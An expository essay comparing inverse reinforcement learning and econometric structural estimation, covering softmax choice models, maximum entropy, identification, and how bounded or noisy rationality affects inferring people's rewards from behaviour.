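# The assumption of unbounded rationality in inverse reinforcement learning and structural estimation

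## How objectives are inferred from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) and structural estimation are methods of inferring people's objectives from their choices. IRL comes from machine learning and structural estimation from econometrics, the statistical branch of economics. In both, a researcher assumes that the recorded choices served some objective and searches for the objective that best explains them. The result is a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation to represent what the agent wants. Economists call this a utility or payoff function.

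An agent's wants alone do not determine its actions, so the researcher also needs an assumption about how the agent chooses actions based on its wants. The usual starting point is unbounded rationality: the agent has a stable reward function, holds correct beliefs about what follows from each action, needs no time or effort to think, and chooses the best available action. People plainly fall short of this. Moreover, any behaviour is optimal under some reward function, which invites the objection that the inference is empty. Judging that objection requires knowing how the inference works, and it works in almost the same way in both fields. In their August 2026 survey, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust compared the two literatures and found nearly the same decision model, choice formula and search procedure in each.

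### Why not simply copy the behaviour?

Copying people's behaviour is easier than inferring their objectives. Given enough pairs of situations and actions, a researcher can tabulate how often a person takes each action in each situation, without assuming that any of the actions are optimal. Machine-learning researchers call this imitation learning or behavioural cloning, and economists call such a summary a reduced-form model. The summary is less useful when conditions change. For example, a table of what drivers did on dry roads contains no information about what they do on ice.

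Economists often face this problem because governments propose policies that nobody has tried. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the highest taxes on new cars in the world and has seldom changed it much. Past data therefore contain almost no variation from which a regression could estimate the effects of a different tax. Gillingham and colleagues (2022) instead estimated Danish car owners' preferences under the high tax, then calculated how owners with those preferences would buy and trade cars under other taxes. They found that a lower tax on new cars, combined with a higher one on petrol, could make most Danes better off, raise more revenue and cut carbon dioxide emissions. Determining whether people would be better off requires a reward function, however rich the data, because purchase data alone do not show this.

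The same problem appears on a smaller scale in the study that established this style of estimation, Rust's *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (1987). Rust examined the decisions of Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance for the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin, and decided each month which engines to replace. The price of an engine had hardly changed, so many different demand curves fit the data equally well, and the data alone could not show how many engines Zurcher would replace if they cost more. Rust drew two of these curves, one from a model in which Zurcher looks ahead and one from a model in which he cares only about the current month. The curves agreed at the actual price of 4,343 dollars but diverged at higher and lower prices.

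Some questions can be answered without inferring objectives. Galiani and Pantano (2021), in *Structural Models*, point out that an economist can use observed variation in wages to estimate how wages affect hours of work, but has no such variation to use for a complicated income tax that a government is about to introduce for the first time. They use "structural" to mean invariant, so the features worth estimating are those that stay the same when the environment changes. The case for inferring rewards therefore depends on the substantive assumption that people's wants stay the same when their circumstances change.

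Machine-learning researchers took up the problem because rewards can be hard to specify. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, and somebody has to define that reward. This is easy for chess (1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw), but Abbeel and Ng observed in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004) that few people could write down exactly how a good driver trades off one consideration against another. Rewards written by hand can also produce odd behaviour. In one experiment that Rawat and Rust cite, racing agents with a hand-made reward for lap times matched human speed but handled the car in a fundamentally different way.

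It is therefore appealing to learn the reward from people who already perform the task well. Stuart Russell posed the IRL problem in 1998, and he and Andrew Ng later called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*). Fu and colleagues (2018) showed why transferability matters by training a four-legged robot "ant" and then disabling two of its legs. An ant trained by an imitation method failed completely, whereas one that could retrain on an inferred reward learned to crawl. The largest application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where Barnes and colleagues (2024) fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent.

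### The decision problem

Both fields describe repeated choice with a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states (the situations the agent can be in), a set of actions, transition probabilities, rewards and a discount factor. The transition probability p(s′ | s, a) is the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′ next period. The reward r(s, a) is what the agent gets from taking action a in state s. The discount factor β, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight the agent gives to next period's rewards relative to this period's. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy π(a | s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s.

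Machine replacement is an example simple enough to work through by hand. In each period the machine is either good or worn, and its owner either keeps it or replaces it. If the owner keeps it, it will be worn next period, whatever its current state. If the owner replaces it, it will be good next period. An observer has watched long enough to know how often the owner makes each choice in each state.

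| State now | Action | State next period | How often the owner does this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Keep | Worn | 90% |
| Good | Replace | Good | 10% |
| Worn | Keep | Worn | 20% |
| Worn | Replace | Good | 80% |

The discount factor is 0.9, so a reward of 10 next period is worth 9 now, and a reward of 10 ten periods away is worth about 3.5. Transitions are certain, so all the randomness lies in the owner's choices. The frequencies imply that the machine is good in 8 out of 17 periods in the long run. The task is to find the reward for each row, which the table does not give.

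The example is a simplified version of Rust's. His state was an engine's mileage since its last replacement, and his main data were ten years of monthly records on 104 buses. He wanted to estimate how costs, as Zurcher saw them, rose with mileage. Engineers had long worked from costs to the best replacement rule. Rust remarked in a footnote that he was solving the "inverse" problem, working from the replacements back to the costs. Machine-learning researchers adopted the same adjective more than a decade later.

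To go backwards one first has to be able to go forwards. Suppose the rewards are known. The value of taking action a in state s is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever the action leads:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + β Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

where the sum runs over the possible next states. For a perfect optimiser, the value V(s) of being in a state is simply the largest of the Q(s, a). This is Bellman's equation. It looks circular, since V depends on Q and Q on V, but it has exactly one solution. One can start from any guess at V, compute Q, take the maximum, and repeat; with a discount factor of 0.9, every round removes at least a tenth of the remaining error.

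### Softmax choice and the soft Bellman equation

Such an optimiser does the same thing every time it is in the same state, unless two actions are equally good. The machine's owner is not this consistent, and neither was Zurcher. Without randomness, Rust's model implies that Zurcher would replace every engine at the same mileage, but the actual replacements ranged from 82,400 to 387,300 miles.

The standard fix at the time was to derive the optimal decision and then add an error term to it. Rust objected that this is incoherent, because the economist derives the model by assuming that the agent optimises, then fits it by assuming that the agent randomly fails to. He instead put the randomness inside the decision problem. In each period, every action has an extra payoff ε(a) that the agent can see and the researcher cannot. For example, the agent may know that an engine sounds wrong or that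 the workshop has a free afternoon. The agent picks the action with the largest Q(s, a) + ε(a), so the choice is optimal but looks random to anyone who cannot see ε.

Two more assumptions make this tractable. The shocks follow a type 1 extreme value distribution (also known as the Gumbel distribution), and they are fresh each period, so that last month's shock tells one nothing about this month's once the state is known. The probability of each action then has an exact formula:

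π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/σ) / Σ exp(Q(s, b)/σ)

with the sum over all available actions b. Economists call it the logit rule and machine-learning researchers the softmax. Better actions are more likely, and only differences in value count. The noise scale σ says how large a difference has to be before it matters. At a noise scale of 1, which is the value in the machine example, an action that is better by 1 gets chosen 73% of the time against a single rival, and one that is better by 2 gets chosen 88% of the time. As σ falls towards zero the agent becomes the perfect optimiser again; as it grows, choice approaches a coin toss.

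The shocks also change how the agent values the future. In place of the maximum there is now a smoothed version of it:

V(s) = σ log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/σ)

Substituting this V into the equation for Q above gives the "soft" Bellman equation. Under this equation, a state is worth slightly more than its best action, because the agent will see the shocks before choosing and can take advantage of a favourable one. With two actions and a noise scale of 1, this premium is largest when the actions are equally good, at 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), and shrinks towards zero as the gap between their values grows.

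The formula follows from assumptions about the shocks and is not an empirical finding about people. Rawat and Rust acknowledge that the extreme value assumption is restrictive and that its appeal is computational, since normally distributed shocks, a natural alternative, give no closed formula. Rust tested the assumption of fresh shocks on his own data. He did not reject it for one group of buses, but he found strong evidence against it for the three newer groups taken together and for the whole sample.

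### The same equations from maximum entropy

IRL reached these formulas by a different route. In 2000 Ng and Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, assumed that an observed policy was optimal and characterised every reward function that would make it so. Many reward functions qualified, so they proposed choosing the one under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. Abbeel and Ng then restricted the reward to a weighted sum of known, measurable features, such as a car's speed or distance from the kerb. Both approaches assume that the demonstrator's policy is clearly better than the alternatives, but real demonstrators are erratic. In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir replaced the single best reward with a probability distribution over rewards, and used a softmax rule to connect rewards to actions.

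Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used a principle from statistical physics to choose among the many patterns of behaviour that share the demonstrator's average features. They chose the most random one, since any other would build in regularities that the data do not require. The measure of randomness is entropy, H = −Σ π(a | s) log π(a | s), which is zero for an agent that always takes the same action in a given state and highest for one that chooses every action with equal probability. They applied the method to taxi drivers in Pittsburgh and, according to Rawat and Rust, predicted nearly 80% of the routes held back for testing. This first version measured the randomness of whole journeys, including randomness from the environment, which biased the modelled agent towards risk where outcomes were uncertain. Ziebart's later version,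 maximum causal entropy, counts only the randomness in the agent's own choices.

Nothing in this mentions private shocks. Yet the policy that solves Ziebart's problem is also the policy of an agent who maximises reward plus a bonus of σ times entropy, and the algebra for a single state is short. Choose probabilities q(a) to maximise

Σ q(a) Q(a) + σ H(q)

Setting the derivative to zero shows that Q(a) − σ log q(a) is the same for every action. So q(a) is proportional to exp(Q(a)/σ), which is the softmax rule. Substituting this back gives a maximum of σ log Σ exp(Q(a)/σ), the soft value.

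In Rust's model, the log-sum and the softmax follow from a property of the Gumbel distribution. The largest of several independent Gumbel variables with the same scale is also a Gumbel variable, its mean involves exactly this log-sum, and the probability that a given action has the highest value is exactly the softmax. Kang (2026) gives the full proof in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*. If the shocks have mean zero and scale 1, and the entropy bonus has weight 1, the two models have the same Bellman equation, which has only one solution, so they also have the same policy. Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2025) use the same setting in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* and note that their results extend easily to other entropy weights. Shocks with a non-zero mean would shift all values equally without changing the choices.

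The machine replacement example shows where the entropy bonus comes from. If the randomness in choices is read as unobserved payoff shocks, the average shock to an action, given that the agent chose it, is −log π(a | s) at a noise scale of 1. When the owner keeps a good machine, as happens 90% of the time, that average is 0.11. When he replaces one, it is 2.30, because he does so only when something the observer cannot see strongly favours it. Weighted by their frequencies, the two average 0.33, which is the entropy of a 90/10 split. For the worn machine, both calculations give 0.50. The same quantity can therefore be treated as a hidden payoff or as a bonus for randomness, and no record of states and actions could distinguish the two. The two fields disagree about what the randomness means.

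### A search within a search

Inference repeats the forward calculation many times. The researcher guesses a reward function, solves the soft Bellman equation to get the policy it implies, and compares that policy with the observed choices. If the guess implies that the owner keeps a good machine only 70% of the time, but the data show the owner keeping one more often, the researcher changes the guess. Zeng, Hong and Garcia (2024), in *Structural Estimation of Markov Decision Processes in High-Dimensional State Space*, describe this as an inner problem, which finds the optimal policy for a given reward, nested in an outer problem, which finds the reward that best fits the observed choices.

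Rust called his version the nested fixed point algorithm. The outer part searches for the parameters that make the observed choices most probable, and the inner part solves the decision problem again at every step. On an IBM PC, with mileage divided into 90 brackets, each evaluation took about four minutes. Rust used a version of Newton's method for the inner part because simple repetition would have been too slow. At his monthly discount factor of 0.9999, repetition can take about 23,000 rounds to cut the error to a tenth of its size, compared with 22 for the machine.

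Rust's estimates suggest an explanation for a small puzzle in the maintenance records. Zurcher replaced engines in the newer buses about 57,600 miles sooner than in an older group, although replacing a newer engine cost roughly 25% more. According to the estimates, he saw monthly maintenance costs as rising by 3.75 dollars for every 5,000 miles on the newer buses, against 1.70 dollars on the older ones. This explanation is sensible, and a table of replacement frequencies could not have supplied it, but it relies on costs that Rust never observed.

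Maximum-entropy IRL has the same two levels. In the outer step, the researcher compares the demonstrator's accumulated features with those of the model's policy. If real taxi drivers spend more time on motorways than the simulated ones, the researcher raises the weight on motorways. The search stops when the totals match. Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues (2021) proved in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates* that, when rewards are weighted sums of features, this adjustment is identical to the one in Rust's algorithm, so the two procedures are the same estimator.

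Much of the later work is meant to avoid the computation that the inner solution requires, which becomes prohibitive when there are many states. Hotz and Miller (1993) estimated the policy directly from the data and used it to calculate values, which avoided solving the problem again for each guess. IRL researchers used neural networks to represent rewards and values. Zeng and colleagues removed the nesting by alternating one improvement of the policy with one adjustment of the reward. All of these methods still assume that the observed choices are optimal once one allows for shocks or for the entropy bonus.

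By the time of Rawat and Rust's survey, the differences between structural estimation and inverse reinforcement learning had narrowed to three: how they solve the decision problem, how they interpret random choice, and what they use the inferred reward for. Economists mostly want to evaluate untried policies, and machine-learning researchers mostly want to automate skilled behaviour. Both therefore need the reward to be valid outside the setting where they inferred it.

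### Identification, counterfactuals and empirical content

Whether an inference from behaviour to objectives holds up depends partly on identification, which concerns what unlimited data could establish. Suppose a machine owner keeps good machines 90% of the time and replaces worn ones 80% of the time. The data identify the owner's reward function if only one would lead to this behaviour, but if several would, the data only narrow it to a set.

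A counterfactual is a prediction of behaviour under conditions that nobody has observed. The table of frequencies does not show how often this owner would replace a worn machine if new ones cost twice as much, or if a kept machine had an even chance of staying good, because it has no row for either case.

The empirical content of a hypothesis is the set of possible observations it rules out. Without private shocks, Rust's model implied that Zurcher always replaced engines at the same mileage, which his records clearly contradicted. Once the shocks are added, every action has some chance of occurring in every state, so the hypothesis that the agent optimises rules out much less. How much less depends on what the researcher assumes about the rewards.

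## Unbounded, noisy and bounded rationality

Unbounded rationality assumes that a person has a stable objective, plans optimally, holds correct beliefs and deliberates without using time or effort. A person can violate one of these assumptions while satisfying the rest, so evidence against one does not refute the others. It therefore matters which of them a given method relies on.

### Four claims in one assumption

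An objective consists of a reward function and the weights on future rewards. Suppose that a machine's owner always gives full weight to the present period and half weight to every later one. Replacing the machine costs 6 immediately and brings in 10 a period later. When the owner considers this a few periods ahead, both amounts count at half, so replacement is worth −3 + 5 = 2 and he plans to do it. When the time comes, the cost counts in full, so replacement is worth −6 + 5 = −1 and he keeps the machine. His objective is unstable because his ranking of the same two actions depends on when he ranks them. This is true even if he foresees his change of mind, calculates without error and knows all about machines.

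*Why Bounded Rationality?* (Conlisk, 1996) describes a simpler case, an experiment by Jack Knetsch. Most students who started with a fancy mug refused to swap it for a large chocolate bar, and most who started with the chocolate refused to swap it for the mug. The choice required no planning, and the students could see both objects. We could still describe their preferences as stable by saying that they consistently value whatever they already own, but then the objective is no longer about mugs and chocolate.

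Other mistakes are failures of planning. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cundy and Filan, 2018) gives the example of a taxi driver who builds routes out of familiar trips. He knows the way to his own workplace, which is next to the passenger's destination, so he goes by way of his workplace instead of taking the direct route. He wants a short journey and has an accurate map, so if working out the direct route would take him no effort, his only mistake is in planning.

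Economists use the term "rational expectations" for the assumption that an agent's beliefs about the consequences of its actions match the true probabilities. Professional tennis can be used to test this assumption because the reward is hard to dispute. It is 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. Rawat and Rust cite work by Anderson and colleagues (2025), who estimated servers' beliefs about how the direction of a serve affects their chance of winning. Anderson and colleagues argue that servers plan well given their beliefs but play suboptimally because those beliefs are slightly distorted.

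Unbounded rationality assumes that deliberation takes no effort. Economists like to argue that nobody leaves a 20-dollar bill lying on the pavement. Conlisk replies by hiding the bill in one of hundreds of cracks, where a walker could find it only by reasoning through a complex pattern of clues. Even a walker who wants the money and knows it is there may do best to walk on, because finding it could take more effort than it is worth.

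The taxi driver's detour could have the same explanation. If planning a new route is tiring, taking the familiar one may be his best choice, even though it is longer. An observer who sees only the taxi's movements cannot tell whether the driver plans badly or makes the best choice given the effort planning takes.

### How people fall short

Conlisk reviewed hundreds of experiments in which people were given problems with objectively correct answers. People saw patterns in random data, misjudged how much new information should change their minds, let money already spent sway them, and gave different answers when the experimenter changed a logically irrelevant detail. The tasks were often simpler than real economic decisions. Conlisk acknowledges that people reason accurately in many experiments, especially after practice. Better incentives and more experience reduce the errors but usually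 don't eliminate them.

Evidence from outside the laboratory is harder to interpret. Consumers tend to buy appliances that are cheap to buy but expensive to run, even when the lower price does not make up for the later electricity bills at any plausible discount rate. They may be short-sighted, but the prediction that they would choose differently also depends on the economist's other assumptions about what consumers want and know, and its failure does not show which assumption was wrong.

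Rawat and Rust use a different kind of evidence to argue that humans cannot be perfect optimisers, namely that the game-playing program AlphaZero beats every human at chess. Chess suits this argument because the objective is agreed, the rules are known, and the best players have practised for most of their lives. A perfect player could not lose a match against any opponent if the players took turns at White. Regular defeats therefore prove that grandmasters play imperfectly, even though nobody knows what perfect play looks like. They do not show how far people fall short when they choose a car or a pension, or whether their mistakes follow a pattern.

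### One formula, several readings

The softmax rule gives the probability of each choice but does not specify why choices are random. Researchers could give at least five explanations for why the owner replaces a good machine 10% of the time.

| Reading of the softmax rule | Why the owner sometimes replaces a good machine | Which claim it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden tastes | Something the observer cannot see made replacement the better choice | None |
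| Preference for randomness | He values being unpredictable | None |
| Least-committal inference | The observer has no grounds for a firmer prediction | Makes no claim about the owner |
| Error | He meant to keep it and chose badly | Optimal planning |
| Costly attention | He did not inspect it closely, because inspection is costly | Free deliberation |

Structural estimation usually attributes seemingly random choices to hidden tastes, which leaves the assumption of unbounded rationality intact. Maximum-entropy IRL also leaves it intact if the entropy bonus is read as part of what the agent wants, so that the agent has a preference for randomness. Rawat and Rust object that it is unclear why anyone would care about the entropy of their own policy. Engineers have a good reason to add the bonus in reinforcement learning, since it keeps a program trying every action while it learns, but that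 isn't evidence that taxi drivers prefer randomness.

Maximum entropy can also be read more modestly, with the softmax describing the observer's ignorance. The weights on the features are then multipliers that the optimisation uses to make the model's average features match the driver's. A researcher could calculate such weights even for a sleepwalker, who isn't choosing anything. To interpret them as what the person wants, the researcher must also assume that the person was choosing at least roughly well. Ziebart and colleagues do assume this, since they describe their aim as recovering a utility function under which a near-optimal policy closely mimics the demonstrations.

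Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat the randomness in the expert's choices as error. The expert tries to maximise reward but can make mistakes, and the inverse of the noise scale, 1/σ, measures the observer's confidence in the expert's ability to choose well. But their softmax uses the values of a perfect optimiser, so the expert may err in the current choice but evaluates the future as if it will make no more errors.

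This affects how much a good machine is worth to the owner. If hidden tastes explain his choices, he expects to benefit from favourable shocks, so at a noise scale of 1 a good machine is worth 0.11 more than the value of keeping it, which is his best action. Under Ramachandran and Amir's assumption, it is worth exactly the value of keeping it. Cundy and Filan mention a third possibility, in which the agent allows for its own future mistakes. A good machine is then worth 0.22 less than the value of keeping it, because the owner expects to take the worse action a tenth of the time and lose 2.20 each time. All three versions can reproduce the owner's choices exactly, but the rewards inferred under each differ slightly.

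### Randomness from costly attention

Matějka and McKay (2015), in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, start from a person who does not know the payoffs but can investigate them. The person decides what to find out and how thoroughly, and pays in proportion to the expected fall in uncertainty, measured by entropy. If the person learns by asking yes-or-no questions, this cost is proportional to the expected number of questions. The person then takes whichever action looks best. Matějka and McKay proved that the probability of taking action a, when the true payoffs are v, is

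P(a | v) = P₀(a) exp(v(a)/λ) / Σ P₀(b) exp(v(b)/λ)

where the sum runs over all actions b, λ is the price of information, and P₀(a) is how often the person takes action a on average over all the situations that might have arisen. If the actions look alike beforehand, the P₀ terms are equal and cancel out. What remains is the softmax rule, with the price of information as the noise scale. If they do not look alike, the person leans towards the actions that seemed promising before any investigation.

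In the machine example, suppose the owner has a large fleet and cannot tell a worn machine from a good one without inspecting it. In the long run he keeps 9 in 17 machines and replaces 8 in 17, so he leans slightly towards keeping. He keeps good machines at odds of 9 to 1. The lean accounts for a factor of 9/8 and the payoffs for the remaining factor of 8, so keeping a good machine is better than replacing it by log 8, or 2.08. A researcher who assumed hidden tastes would get log 9, or 2.20. The owner replaces worn machines at odds of 4 to 1 despite the lean, so replacing one is better than keeping it by log 4.5, or 1.50. Under hidden tastes, the researcher would get log 4, or 1.39.

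The frequencies are identical in the two analyses, and more records from this fleet would only measure them more precisely. The calculation simplifies by treating each inspection as a separate problem, as Matějka and McKay's model does. Rawat and Rust point out that a full model of repeated choices would have to track how the person's beliefs change.

Replacing the Gumbel shocks with another distribution does not distinguish the readings either. In *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention*, Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues (2017) proved that the choice probabilities from almost any model of payoffs plus random shocks also follow from a model of costly attention, given a suitable measure of the cost of information. Conversely, the choice probabilities from any costly-attention model that uses a cost measure in the family they consider also follow from a model of payoffs plus random shocks.

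Adding an option can distinguish inattention from hidden tastes. Matějka and McKay describe a choice between a certain payoff of ½ and an action that pays 1 in an unlikely state and nothing otherwise. If that state is unlikely enough, an inattentive person does not investigate and always takes the certain ½. Now add an action that wins a large sum in the likely state and loses the same sum in the unlikely one. With so much at stake, it becomes worth finding out which state holds, and someone who finds evidence of the unlikely state may take the action that pays 1 there. The new option has then made an existing one more popular, which hidden tastes cannot explain, because under that account a new option can only draw choices away from the old ones.

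In a better-known example, a traveller takes the train half the time and a red bus half the time. If the bus company adds an identical blue bus, the ordinary softmax rule predicts that the traveller will take each of the three a third of the time. An inattentive traveller who knows that the buses are the same treats them as one option and still takes the train half the time. This is weaker evidence for limited attention, since a model with hidden tastes can make the same prediction if the shocks to the two buses are correlated.

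Researchers can also change the stakes. In *Rationally inattentive intertemporal choice*, people chose between smaller, earlier rewards and larger, later ones, and their choices became less random and less short-sighted as the rewards grew. This would be expected if people attend more closely when more is at stake, and a model in which attention takes effort fitted the data better than standard models of discounting. Economists have begun to build estimation methods on the same idea, as in *Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models* (2026).

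### Noise and bias

Noisy rationality, also known as Boltzmann rationality, is the assumption that people's choices follow the softmax rule. Bounded rationality is choosing under limits of calculation, attention, memory or foresight. The softmax is a poor model of these limits because of the errors it predicts. Under the softmax, the best action is always the most likely one, mistakes that lose more reward are less likely, and one mistake does not make the same mistake more likely later. Conlisk reports that the reasoning errors in experiments are "typically systematic". People who rely on a rule of thumb err in the same direction whenever the rule does, so averaging over many choices does not remove the error.

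A commuter wants to get to work quickly. One route takes 20 minutes and another takes 30, but she learned the slow one first and has never worked out the alternative, so she takes the slow route every morning. If the ten minutes are worth 1 unit to her and the noise scale is 1, the softmax rule gives the slow route a 27% chance each day, and the chance of 20 slow mornings in a row is about four in a trillion. Raising the noise scale increases that chance, but only to about one in a million, which is the chance if she chose by tossing a coin every morning.

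No amount of noise makes this behaviour likely as long as the objective is a short journey. A researcher who assumes noisy rationality but is free to choose the objective can easily fit the behaviour by concluding that the traveller enjoys the slow route, which mistakes a repeated error for a preference. Cundy and Filan give the example of a person who crosses the city by taxi because it never occurs to them to borrow a friend's bicycle, and warn that an algorithm should not conclude that the person likes sitting in taxis.

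*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) deals with repetition by assigning probabilities to whole policies instead of separate actions. In a simplified version for the commuter, there is a 27% chance that she is someone who always takes the slow route. One slow morning is then enough to predict the next, and 20 in a row are no more surprising than one. Laidlaw and Dragan found that their model did as well as models trained by imitation at predicting people's behaviour and helping programs collaborate with them, while using far less data. The model allows mistakes to persist, but it has no theory of which mistakes people make, so those have to be learned from observed behaviour.

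Giving the commuter a navigation app would be more informative than watching her for another month. If she has never worked out the fast route, she will probably switch to it. If she likes the scenery, she will ignore the app.

### Optimising with the cost of thinking included

Perhaps the commuter is making no mistake, because working out a new route is not worth the trouble. Resource rationality generalises this idea into the hypothesis that people make the best use of a limited capacity to think. Under this hypothesis, of all the ways to reach a decision, including habits and rules of thumb, people use the one with the highest expected reward after subtracting a penalty for the thinking it requires. Rational inattention is the version in which the penalty is for acquiring and processing information, as in Matějka and McKay's model.

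The softmax rule can also come from a cost of thinking in general. Cundy and Filan cite a derivation by Ortega and Braun (2013), in which an agent starts out indifferent between its actions and spends effort to depart from that indifference. With n actions, the cost of choosing with probabilities q is

σ (log n − H(q))

where H is entropy. This cost is zero for an agent that picks at random and highest for one that always takes the same action. Since log n is a constant, subtracting this cost from the expected value gives the same best probabilities as adding a bonus of σ times entropy. A taste for randomness and an effort of being precise are therefore the same term in the equation. For the machine's owner, at a noise scale of 1, the effort comes to 0.37 when the machine is good and 0.19 when it is worn.

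Models that penalize deliberation keep the structure of unbounded rationality. Matějka and McKay's agent has a stable objective, holds correct beliefs about how likely each set of payoffs is, and finds the best of all possible ways to investigate. The models drop only the assumption that deliberation carries no penalty, and they still make that assumption about the agent's decision on how much to deliberate. Penalizing that decision too would start a regress.

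As descriptions of behaviour, however, these models differ observably from unbounded rationality. They allow people to take actions that are worse than the best one available, to overlook options entirely, and to improve when the stakes rise. They also exclude some behaviour, provided we know roughly how much effort thinking takes. If the commuter could find the fast route with an hour's effort, she would recover the hour in six days. A resource-rational person who expected to make the journey for years would put in the hour, so a detour that lasts for years counts against the hypothesis.

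Researchers seldom measure deliberation cost separately, which is a weakness of this approach. If they may set it at whatever value fits, they can explain away any departure from unbounded rationality. Conlisk proposes to limit this freedom by requiring such departures to vary systematically with deliberation cost. The experiments partly support him. Errors shrink when incentives and practice improve, as they should if people were limiting their thinking to save effort, but many shrink only a little, which suggests that deliberation cost is not the whole explanation.

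In other models of bounded rationality, the agent does not optimise at any level. Herbert Simon's satisficer accepts the first option that is good enough, and its threshold and order of search need not be the best ones given the costs. A grandmaster who loses to AlphaZero may be making ideal use of a human brain or may be following habits that a better-organised human would drop, so AlphaZero's victories do not help to choose between these views. Rawat and Rust note that relatively little work has been done on inferring the rewards of boundedly rational agents, or on establishing whether people settle for "good enough" because they cannot optimise or because they hold false beliefs.

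## Why researchers keep the assumption

Defenders of unbounded rationality argue that it predicts behaviour well enough, that the alternatives are worse, or that researchers cannot begin to infer wants from behaviour without it. Nobody defends it as a literal description of people. Some of the arguments for it, if correct, would justify trusting an inferred reward, while others only explain why researchers keep making the assumption. Conlisk collected and answered eight arguments that were common among economists. These concern economic models in general, and researchers who infer rewards have further reasons for making the assumption.

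### Acting as if

The most influential argument comes from a 1953 essay by the economist Milton Friedman. According to Conlisk, Friedman grants that people are not unboundedly rational but asks whether they act approximately as if they were. Friedman and Leonard Savage had earlier used the example of an expert billiards player, who plays as if he had mastered the laws of physics. Someone who calculated the best shot from those laws would predict the player's shots well, even though the player makes no such calculation.

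Conlisk replies that Friedman's argument supports assuming optimisation only when people act as if they optimise, and that the same logic supports a different model when they don't. The experiments show plenty of both, so the argument cannot settle the matter for all cases.

Structural models have passed some demanding predictive tests. Rawat and Rust cite Todd and Wolpin (2006) and Lee and colleagues (2026), who estimated models from the control groups of field experiments and accurately predicted how behaviour would change in the treatment groups. This is much better evidence than a close fit to the data used to estimate the model. But it supports the whole model, including the assumed form of the reward and the assumed beliefs, so it does not show that the predictions were accurate because of the assumption that people optimise.

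Berg and Gigerenzer (2010) point out in *As-If Behavioral Economics* that behavioural economists also rely on the "as if" argument, even though they set out to make economics more realistic. In prospect theory, their best-known model of risky choice, people transform every probability and payoff, multiply each transformed probability by its transformed payoff, add up the products and pick the gamble with the highest total. Few would claim that people really do this. Berg and Gigerenzer also report Starmer's (2005) observation that Friedman and Savage defended "as if" by relying on an unstated account of how people think, although they were arguing that economists can ignore how people think. In the billiards example, we expect the expert to play as if he knew physics only because we know that he has practised, and we would not expect the same of a beginner.

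Friedman's argument has a further problem when the aim is to infer what someone wants. The expert's shots don't show that he knows mechanics, and similarly, a machine's owner who acts as if he were minimising certain costs may not care about those costs. This doesn't matter to an economist who only wants to forecast engine sales, but it does matter to one who wants to know whether Danes would be better off under a different car tax, because the answer depends on what Danes want. So even where people do act as if they optimise, Friedman's argument justifies using the inferred reward for prediction but not for judging welfare.

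### Practice and competition

Practice could lead people to act as if they were cleverer than they are. If they eventually learn the best action, economists can assume that action without modelling the learning. Conlisk lists the conditions that favour such learning: rewards for success, many chances to practise, good feedback, little effort at each attempt, a simple task and stable circumstances. For example, bidders in laboratory auctions often pay more than the prize is worth, but Garvin and Kagel (1994) found that bidders stopped doing this after many auctions of the same design.

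Decisions that span a lifetime meet almost none of these conditions. A young person planning how much to save gets no practice and no feedback, and the world will probably change before the plan is complete. Conlisk compares this person to a billiards beginner taking a first shot in poor light, on a warped and moving table, while friends and relatives guide the cue. Professional experience does not always help either. Timmermann (1994) argued that investors in British shares could not have learned to form correct expectations from the historical record without good prior information about how share prices behave in the long run.

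The learning argument is also weakest for policies that nobody has tried, which is where structural models are most useful, because it supports assuming optimal behaviour only under conditions that people have lived with. Danish car owners, for example, have long lived with a high tax on new cars. If the government cut the tax, they would start with habits formed under the old one, and a model of optimal choice would at best describe them after they had adjusted. Practice is therefore a much stronger reason to assume optimality when estimating the reward than when using it to predict how people will respond to a new policy.

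Competition might produce the same result by eliminating those who choose badly. Conlisk finds that this works for firms only under some conditions. Because calculation uses resources, a firm that follows a simple rule of thumb may outlast one that works out the best decision. De Long and colleagues (1990) showed that traders who accept too much risk can earn higher returns than rational traders and come to dominate a market. The argument is weaker still for individuals. Firms often fail for lack of profits, but, as Conlisk points out, people seldom die from suboptimal choices. Wasteful shoppers, for example, survive but live less well.

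Theorists have a subtler version of this argument, in which tricksters exploit anyone whose choices are inconsistent by offering a series of trades that each look attractive but together leave the victim poorer. Conlisk replies that the victim can refuse to deal with them, for example by hanging up the phone, so people can avoid exploitation without replacing a bad rule of thumb with a better one.

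### Discipline

Researchers also worry that, without the assumption of optimisation, they could invent a new mistake to explain each new fact, since there are countless ways to miss the best action. The assumption is supposed to prevent this, because once the researcher has specified the rewards, beliefs and constraints, the behaviour follows.

A model with too much freedom can fit many data sets without predicting new ones any better, and assuming optimisation does not remove this danger. Berg and Gigerenzer discuss a model by Fehr and Schmidt (1999) in which people care about having more or less than others. They report a complaint by Binmore and Shaked (2007) that Fehr and Schmidt used inconsistent parameter values for different data sets. The people in this model are perfect optimisers, and all of the model's freedom is in what they want.

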